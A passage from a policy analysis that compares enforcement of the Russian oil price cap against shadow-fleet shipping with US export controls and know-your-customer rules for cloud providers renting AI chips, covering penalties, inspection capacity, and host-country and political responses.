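| Tencent | Osaka, Japan | About 15,000 Blackwell chips | 45 times |

At the usual 40% utilisation, the Osaka chips could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about nine days. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, also rents a lot of capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor. No public register lists such contracts, so the total is unknown.

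The Malaysian case involved several kinds of jurisdiction shopping. According to the Wall Street Journal, four engineers flew in from Beijing with suitcases full of hard drives and loaded the data onto the rented servers. Their employer had first rented through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Singapore began to scrutinize such deals, the employer set up a company in Kuala Lumpur with Malaysian directors.

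These rentals appear to have been lawful at the time. The main exception was computing for weapons or military intelligence, which BIS warned data centres about in May 2025. BIS now also claims that some earlier chip shipments for Chinese tenants already needed a licence. Smuggling chips into China was illegal throughout.

The Gulf states have had to choose more openly between American chips and Chinese partners. G42, the leading AI company in Abu Dhabi, began removing Chinese equipment in 2023 and sold its Chinese investments to keep access to American technology. Large rentals of restricted chips by Chinese customers are less well documented in the Gulf than in Southeast Asia.

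### A rule that crosses borders

BIS's November 2026 rule would have covered both of the unnamed company's moves, because it applies to subsidiaries based on their ultimate parent. It also covers chips in data centres "wherever located". Although Japan is not on BIS's list of high-risk countries, Tencent's landlord in Osaka would therefore need a licence to continue, unless the chips serve only an exempt use.

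The rule still depends on someone identifying the parent company. A company that uses a nominee in Singapore to hide its Chinese owner is doing much the same as a tanker that falsely claims to be registered under a country's flag.

BIS therefore wants help from the countries where the data centres are. If a country tolerates evasion, BIS may restrict imports from it, require licences for more chip exports or lower its standing in the export control system. It may also blacklist foreign companies involved in the evasion or temporarily stop exports to them. These threats are stronger than anything the coalition used against flag states. Cameroon earns modest fees from its ship registry, while Malaysia has attracted nearly 100 billion dollars of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

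Threatening a whole country is also imprecise. Its government may not know about the evasion it is accused of tolerating, because most countries do not require cloud providers to identify their customers. And if the US cut off a country's supply of American chips, local data centres would have more reason to buy Chinese ones.

### How host countries responded

None of the four Southeast Asian governments openly resisted the rule in its first days. Malaysia told its data centres to comply. Singapore said it did not condone companies using their connection with Singapore to break other countries' laws, and began discussing the details with American officials. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, also reports that Thailand promised closer scrutiny of data centres and that Indonesia asked its industry how the rule would affect investment.

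Malaysia and Indonesia had already begun to investigate. Malaysia's trade ministry was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported imported chips. In Indonesia, officials raided Megaspeed's subsidiary as part of an inquiry the FBI had requested and found server racks with the chips missing.

These governments have reasons to sound cooperative, so their statements are weaker evidence than the raid. They also have a lot to lose from strict enforcement. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, warns that the crackdown could end the region's data-centre boom, and The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports a call in Malaysia for clearer guidance on the licences. The number of suspicious customers the hosts report to BIS will be a better test than their November statements.

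### Ships and data centres

Moving to a country with weaker rules is harder for the owner of a large cluster of chips than for the owner of a tanker. A tanker can change its flag between voyages and carry on with the same business. The cluster's owner has to move the hardware. Moving 10,000 chips to another country takes months, and an exporter or customs office may notice. Until the chips leave, the government of the country they are in can send inspectors or cut off the data centre's power.

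The customer can leave much faster. Fifteen trillion tokens of text take up roughly 60 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can copy in about 14 hours. A developer with a contract ready could restart a training run in another country within a day or so. Video takes much longer to send, which is probably why the engineers from Beijing carried hard drives.

A large developer would have trouble finding enough chips elsewhere. Many operators could accommodate a customer that needs 760 H100s, but few have 15,000 idle Blackwell chips. The developer would have to reserve its next cluster long before leaving the old one, and if operators had to report large reservations, regulators could learn of the move in advance.

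Nobody can lie for long about which country a data center is in, so the equivalent of a ship sailing under a false flag is a customer that lies about its parent company.

### Where to attach a KYC duty

A government writing a KYC rule for cloud providers has to decide what connection to its territory makes a rental subject to the rule, and each option leaves a different loophole.

| The duty depends on | The easiest way out | Who is best placed to enforce it |
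|---|---|---|
| The provider's home country | Use a provider from another country | The provider's own government |
| The site of the data centre | Rent in another country | The host government |
| The origin of the chip | Use Chinese chips | The United States |
| The customer's parent company | Hide the parent or move the headquarters | Whoever can identify the real owner |

The chip is the best basis for a wide-reaching rule, because a rule tied to the chip covers Malaysian as well as American providers, and a chip's origin cannot change. Anyone operating a large cluster of covered chips would have to identify its users. Congress would need to impose the same duty inside the United States, where export law does not apply. The host government should have the power to inspect the site, because American officials cannot enter a data centre in Johor without permission.

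A customer's parent company should matter less for a rule on AI training than it does for BIS's rules. BIS wants to limit Chinese companies in particular, so those companies benefit from appearing to be based elsewhere. If every developer had to report a training run of 10^25 FLOP, a developer would gain nothing by moving its headquarters to Singapore. Providers would still need to identify the parent company, mainly so that a regulator could add up one developer's use across several accounts.

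Under the law on stateless ships, a ship that cannot prove its nationality loses the protection that a flag would give it. A cloud provider could similarly refuse a large cluster to any customer that cannot prove who owns it, without having to show that the owner is Chinese. The refusal should apply only above a high threshold, since small firms in countries with poor company records would otherwise suffer most.

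The number of countries that must take part depends mainly on the size of the training run. Few places can host a cluster of 100,000 H100s, so cooperation from the chip-producing countries and perhaps one or two dozen hosts might be enough. But a cluster of 760 H100s could be almost anywhere, so nearly every country would have to join to control runs of that size, and the history of ship flags suggests that some would not.

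Even if every other country cooperated, Chinese developers could still train their models in China, just as shadow tankers could still fly the Russian flag after weak registries closed. Switching to the Russian flag costs a shipowner little, and the ship can carry as much oil as before. But a developer that has to move from a data centre in Osaka to one in China loses access to scarce Blackwell chips and may have to wait for slower ones.

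## Whether providers and governments keep enforcing

The last premise of the argument for using service providers is that they and their governments gain more by enforcing the rule than by looking away. A provider with a doubtful customer gains by refusing if

profit from the customer < chance of a penalty × size of the penalty

A penalty follows only if the customer really is breaking the rule, officials find out, and they decide to act.

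### What a doubtful customer is worth

The profits in the table are assumptions. The insurer earns $10,000 on a voyage and risks a fine of £1 million, the fixed part of the British maximum. The shipowner earns an extra $1 million by carrying Russian oil, but would lose half the value of a $35 million tanker if the US listed it. The cloud provider keeps a fifth of the $175 million that a customer pays to rent 10,000 H100s for a year. US export law allows fines of up to twice the value of a transaction.

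| Provider | Profit | Penalty | Chance of a penalty above which refusing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | $10,000 | $1.3 million | 0.8% |
| Shipowner | $1 million | $17.5 million | 6% |
| Cloud provider, maximum fine | $35 million | $350 million | 10% |
| Cloud provider, fine of twice its profit | $35 million | $70 million | 50% |

The bottom row roughly matches the case of Seagate, an American hard drive maker. In 2023 it agreed to pay 300 million dollars, then BIS's largest penalty of its kind, for supplying Huawei with more than a billion dollars' worth of drives. BIS estimated that the penalty was more than twice Seagate's profit on the sales. A company facing a fine on that scale could still expect to profit from breaking the rule if it thought its chance of getting caught was well under half.

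### Penalties under the price cap

The US Treasury took ten months to punish anyone under the price cap. In October 2023 it sanctioned two ships and their owners in Turkey and the United Arab Emirates (Nelson Mullins, 2023). At the end of that year it questioned ship managers in about 30 countries about 100 suspect vessels (National Law Review). In January 2025 it sanctioned more than 180 vessels at once, along with two large oil producers (U.S. Treasury, *Treasury Intensifies Sanctions Against Russia by Targeting Russia’s Oil Production and Exports*). These measures fell mostly on foreign shipowners, traders and oil companies, and hardly at all on the American firms that had served them.

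Britain investigated its own firms but was slow to fine them. By August 2024 OFSI had opened 52 investigations into suspected breaches of the cap and closed 15, without issuing a fine. Its biggest recent penalties were for sanctions breaches unrelated to the cap. Citibank's London branch had to pay £4.73 million in August 2026, mostly for breaches in 2022 (OFSI, *Imposition of Monetary Penalty*, 2026). Sabre Global Technologies received a penalty of just over £1 million (TLT, *What the first three OFSI settlements tell us about UK sanctions enforcement*, 2026).

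OFSI's *Svarog Penalty* (2025) describes a much smaller case, in which OFSI fined a shipping and trading company £5,000 for an information offence, which usually means failing to answer OFSI's questions properly. A fine that small gives a firm with a breach to hide only a weak incentive to answer honestly, since an honest answer could cost it £1 million. OFSI has since introduced fixed penalties for such offences, according to Akin's *UK OFSI Updates Enforcement and Monetary Penalties Guidance* (2026). It also wants to double the maximum fine to £2 million or the full value of the breach, whichever is greater, but Stephenson Harwood notes that this needs legislation.

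Each of the EU's 27 member states enforces the cap against its own companies. A Greek shipowner therefore answers mainly to the Greek government, which has fought to keep the business.

The small number of fines does not prove that officials were lax, because the safe harbour protects honest insurers. But oil prices in October 2026 suggest that many attestations were false, so many breaches have evidently gone unpunished.

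### Who would inspect the data centres

BIS has imposed larger fines than OFSI, but it has few staff to find violations. In 2024 it had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australasia. Its annual budget was about $191 million, not much more than the cost of renting 10,000 H100s for a year. Congress has since raised the budget, but the November 2026 rule also made BIS responsible for reviewing licence applications from data centres around the world.

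The shortage of inspectors would be cheap to fix for the largest clusters. The world has at most about 2,000 clusters of 10,000 H100s, so 50 inspectors who each visited 40 sites a year could check them all. Even at half a million dollars each, the inspectors would cost 25 million dollars a year. Checking everyone who rents 760 chips would take far more people, and many of those customers would be harmless.

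### Refusing lawful customers

A provider that fears penalties may also turn away customers who have done nothing wrong. Suppose that one cargo in 50 breaks the price cap, the insurer cannot tell which one, and officials punish every breach. If the expected fine is 26,000 dollars per cargo and the insurer's profit is only 10,000 dollars per cargo, the insurer is better off refusing all 50 customers, including the 49 honest ones.

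JD Supra's *U.S. Ramps Up Sanctions on Companies* explains that the coalition designed the safe harbour partly to stop insurers and banks from pulling out like this. The safe harbour only partly worked, because the paperwork still discouraged insurers from covering Russian oil, even when it was sold at a legal price.

Banks have done the same on a larger scale. To send money abroad, a small bank usually needs a larger bank, called a correspondent, to make payments for it. The number of active correspondent banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, even though the value of the payments grew. Banks withdrew most from countries with weak controls on illicit money. Low profits explain part of the decline, but banks also blamed the cost of checks and the risk of fines. In 2013 Barclays decided to close the accounts of most of its money-transfer customers, including Dahabshiil, a major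 channel for money that Somalis abroad sent to their families. Dahabshiil had to go to court to delay the closure.

Cloud providers would probably treat small foreign developers similarly. At the profit margin assumed above, a provider would make a profit of 3.5 million dollars from renting 1,000 H100s to a start-up for a year, and the maximum fine is 35 million. If the provider expected BIS to catch every violation, it would refuse any start-up it thought had more than a 10% chance of hiding a Chinese parent. Doubling the fine would lower the threshold to 5% and exclude more honest customers. Better information would help more than bigger fines, and a 50,000-dollar investigation of the start-up would cost less than 2% of the profit.

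### Enforcement when oil is expensive

Governments also weigh the cost of enforcement, which for oil is mainly a higher price at the petrol pump. In 2022 Poland wanted a cap of about 30 dollars a barrel, but the coalition chose 60, partly so that Russia would keep exporting. The United States has since been toughest when oil was fairly cheap. It sanctioned the 180 vessels after the 2024 election, in the last days of the Biden administration, and Rosneft and Lukoil in October 2025. It paused its own cap when the war in the Gulf raised prices.

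American and European policy moved further apart in October 2026. *Trump Weighs Lifting Shadow Fleet Sanctions as Tanker Rates Soar* (Gardner and Renshaw, 2026) reports that Trump had lifted sanctions on Russian diesel until 7 April, less than a month before midterm elections in which high fuel prices were a risk for the Republicans. Because freight rates were at a record, his administration was also considering letting listed tankers carry oil that was not under American sanctions.

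Days later the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, said investors would be able to buy sanctioned tankers and return them to legal trade. The Treasury would have to approve each ship, according to FleetLeaks' *US Opens Approval Route for Sanctioned Tankers to Rejoin Legal Oil Trades* (2026). Vivdych's *From “bad-guy fleet” to “good-guy fleet”* (2026) notes that Wright did not spell out the terms.

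The plan could take ships away from Russia, but it also makes listing a weaker deterrent. If the owner in the table could sell a listed tanker to an approved buyer and lose only 5 million dollars, the chance of a penalty would have to exceed 20%, rather than 6%, to deter the owner. The research company Energy Aspects expected the plan to have little effect on freight rates, because most tankers listed over Russian or Venezuelan links had been trading anyway.

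Britain, by contrast, tightened its sanctions that month. It listed two more Russian oil companies and 12 more tankers, bringing its total to over 600, and urged its allies to tighten restrictions on shipping services (Schuler (2026), in *UK Tightens Russian Oil Sanctions as U.S. Weighs Relief*). But it did not always use its powers. FleetLeaks' *UK Accused of Failing to Enforce Russia Sanctions* (2026) describes a listed tanker, the Leruo, that carried 300,000 barrels of Russian diesel past Shetland without British forces stopping it. The cargo may have been going to North America, and Washington had just relaxed its restrictions.

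A single member state can hold up an EU sanctions package. In July 2026 Greece withheld its support for the 21st package because of limits on shipping Russian liquefied gas. Cyprus Mail's *EU sanctions on Russia meet resistance from Greek shipping sector* (2026) describes the fear that such limits would drive ships and business out of Europe's control. *Greek gas concession unlocks EU’s Russia sanctions package* (Verhelst and Munster, 2026) reports that the member states settled the gas dispute and froze the oil cap in the same deal.

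One advantage of a divided coalition is that no single government can lift all the restrictions. If Washington clears a tanker, European and British rules may still prevent insurers from covering it. American controls on AI chips have no such backup because they depend mostly on one government.

### Stopping fuel on its way to Russia

At the Paris meeting of 4 December 2026, governments also discussed a "reverse maritime services ban", which would deny flags, insurance and port services to ships taking fuel to Russia. Ukrainian attacks on refineries had left Russia short of petrol. MarineLink's *Ukraine Allies Weigh Sanctions on Oil Shipments to Russia* (2026) reports that India, Morocco and Turkey supplied most of the petrol Russia imported by sea in November.

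Such a ban should be easier to sustain than the price cap because it would not keep any Russian oil off the market, and others could buy the petrol that Russia could not. Insurers would need to know only the cargo and its destination. But some EU members opposed the idea, and diplomats said it could hurt partners such as Turkey and South Korea and might have to be phased in. Concern about partners' trade can therefore weaken a coalition even when a measure poses little risk to the oil price.

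### Megaspeed and the talks with China

For AI chips, enforcement competes with the American government's aim of a stable relationship with China. The US put Megaspeed on the Entity List in November 2026, about 17 months after American agents had inspected its premises. That month, Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said on television that four departments and agencies had wanted to list the company "for months", but that "Commerce has the pen" (Lotz (2026), in *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). Only the Commerce Department had the power to list it (Rogelberg (2026), in *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*).

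The Associated Press called Bessent's criticism an "unusually public rebuke" of Commerce in *Bessent blames Lutnick for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026), published by BNN Bloomberg. The article also cites a New York Times report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had resisted tighter limits on sales of Nvidia's more advanced chips to China.

According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. Trump left for Asia that day, expecting to meet Xi Jinping for the third time that year, during a fragile trade truce. The criminal investigation of Megaspeed may have been another reason to wait. Still, officials have little reason to hurry with the next case when the president publicly treats delay as reasonable.

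The US government had a financial interest in chip sales too. When Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, he said the United States would take 25% of the proceeds.

The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November 2026 rule, which came out of the same dispute. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule written outside BIS. The White House can evidently overrule a reluctant agency. But BIS still has to process the licences and investigate violations, and an agency can quietly neglect a rule that others imposed on it. BIS's decisions after the February 2027 deadline for existing data centres will be better evidence of its commitment than the text of the rule.

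### Providers that own part of their customers

Many cloud providers have a financial stake in the developers they serve, unlike insurers, which have no stake in the oil they cover. After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft held a stake of about 27% in the company, worth roughly 135 billion dollars. If enforcing a rule delayed a model and reduced OpenAI's value by 1%, Microsoft would lose 1.35 billion dollars on its stake, almost four times the maximum fine in the table, and would also lose the rent OpenAI would have paid.

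A provider that competes with its customer has a reason to enforce too strictly. Google rents chips to Anthropic, owns part of it and sells competing models. As an investor, Google gains if Anthropic's next training run goes ahead, but as a competitor it could gain from suspending the run over a minor gap in the paperwork. A KYC rule could also require Anthropic to tell Google about its plans.

Personal ties can also create a conflict of interest. If a chip supplier's chief executive has a close relationship with an executive at a customer, the conflict exists whether or not it affects the supplier's checks on that customer.

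A regulator could reduce these conflicts by taking the hardest decisions away from the provider. The provider would send its meter readings to the regulator, the developer would send its plans directly to the regulator, and only the regulator could order a suspension.

### Audits, reports and automatic penalties

An independent auditor could check whether providers enforce the rules, but a provider that chooses and pays its auditor may get a lenient one. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. Auditors of cloud providers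 could work under the same terms.

Mandatory reports help if they contain facts that a regulator can compare, such as each large customer's chip-hours. Reports of suspicion are less useful. American banks risk a penalty if they fail to report a suspicious transaction but rarely face consequences for reporting a harmless one. They filed about 4.6 million reports in 2023, and investigators can follow up on only a small share.

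Automatic penalties would leave less room for delay. A provider that missed a report could owe a fixed amount for each day it was late and be barred from accepting new large customers until it filed. The daily amount would have to exceed what the provider gained by not filing, or it would have the same weakness as the £5,000 fine. Automatic penalties suit missing reports better than false ones, because someone has to establish that a report is false.

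Governments can also suspend an automatic rule, as the EU did with its formula for the oil cap. The EU's suspension kept the cap strict, but the American pause in March 2026 removed a restriction just as easily. For AI chips, ABC News reports that senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for sales to China. Congress could also review any waiver of a training rule, requiring the government to publish its reasons and letting the waiver expire after 90 days unless Congress renewed it.
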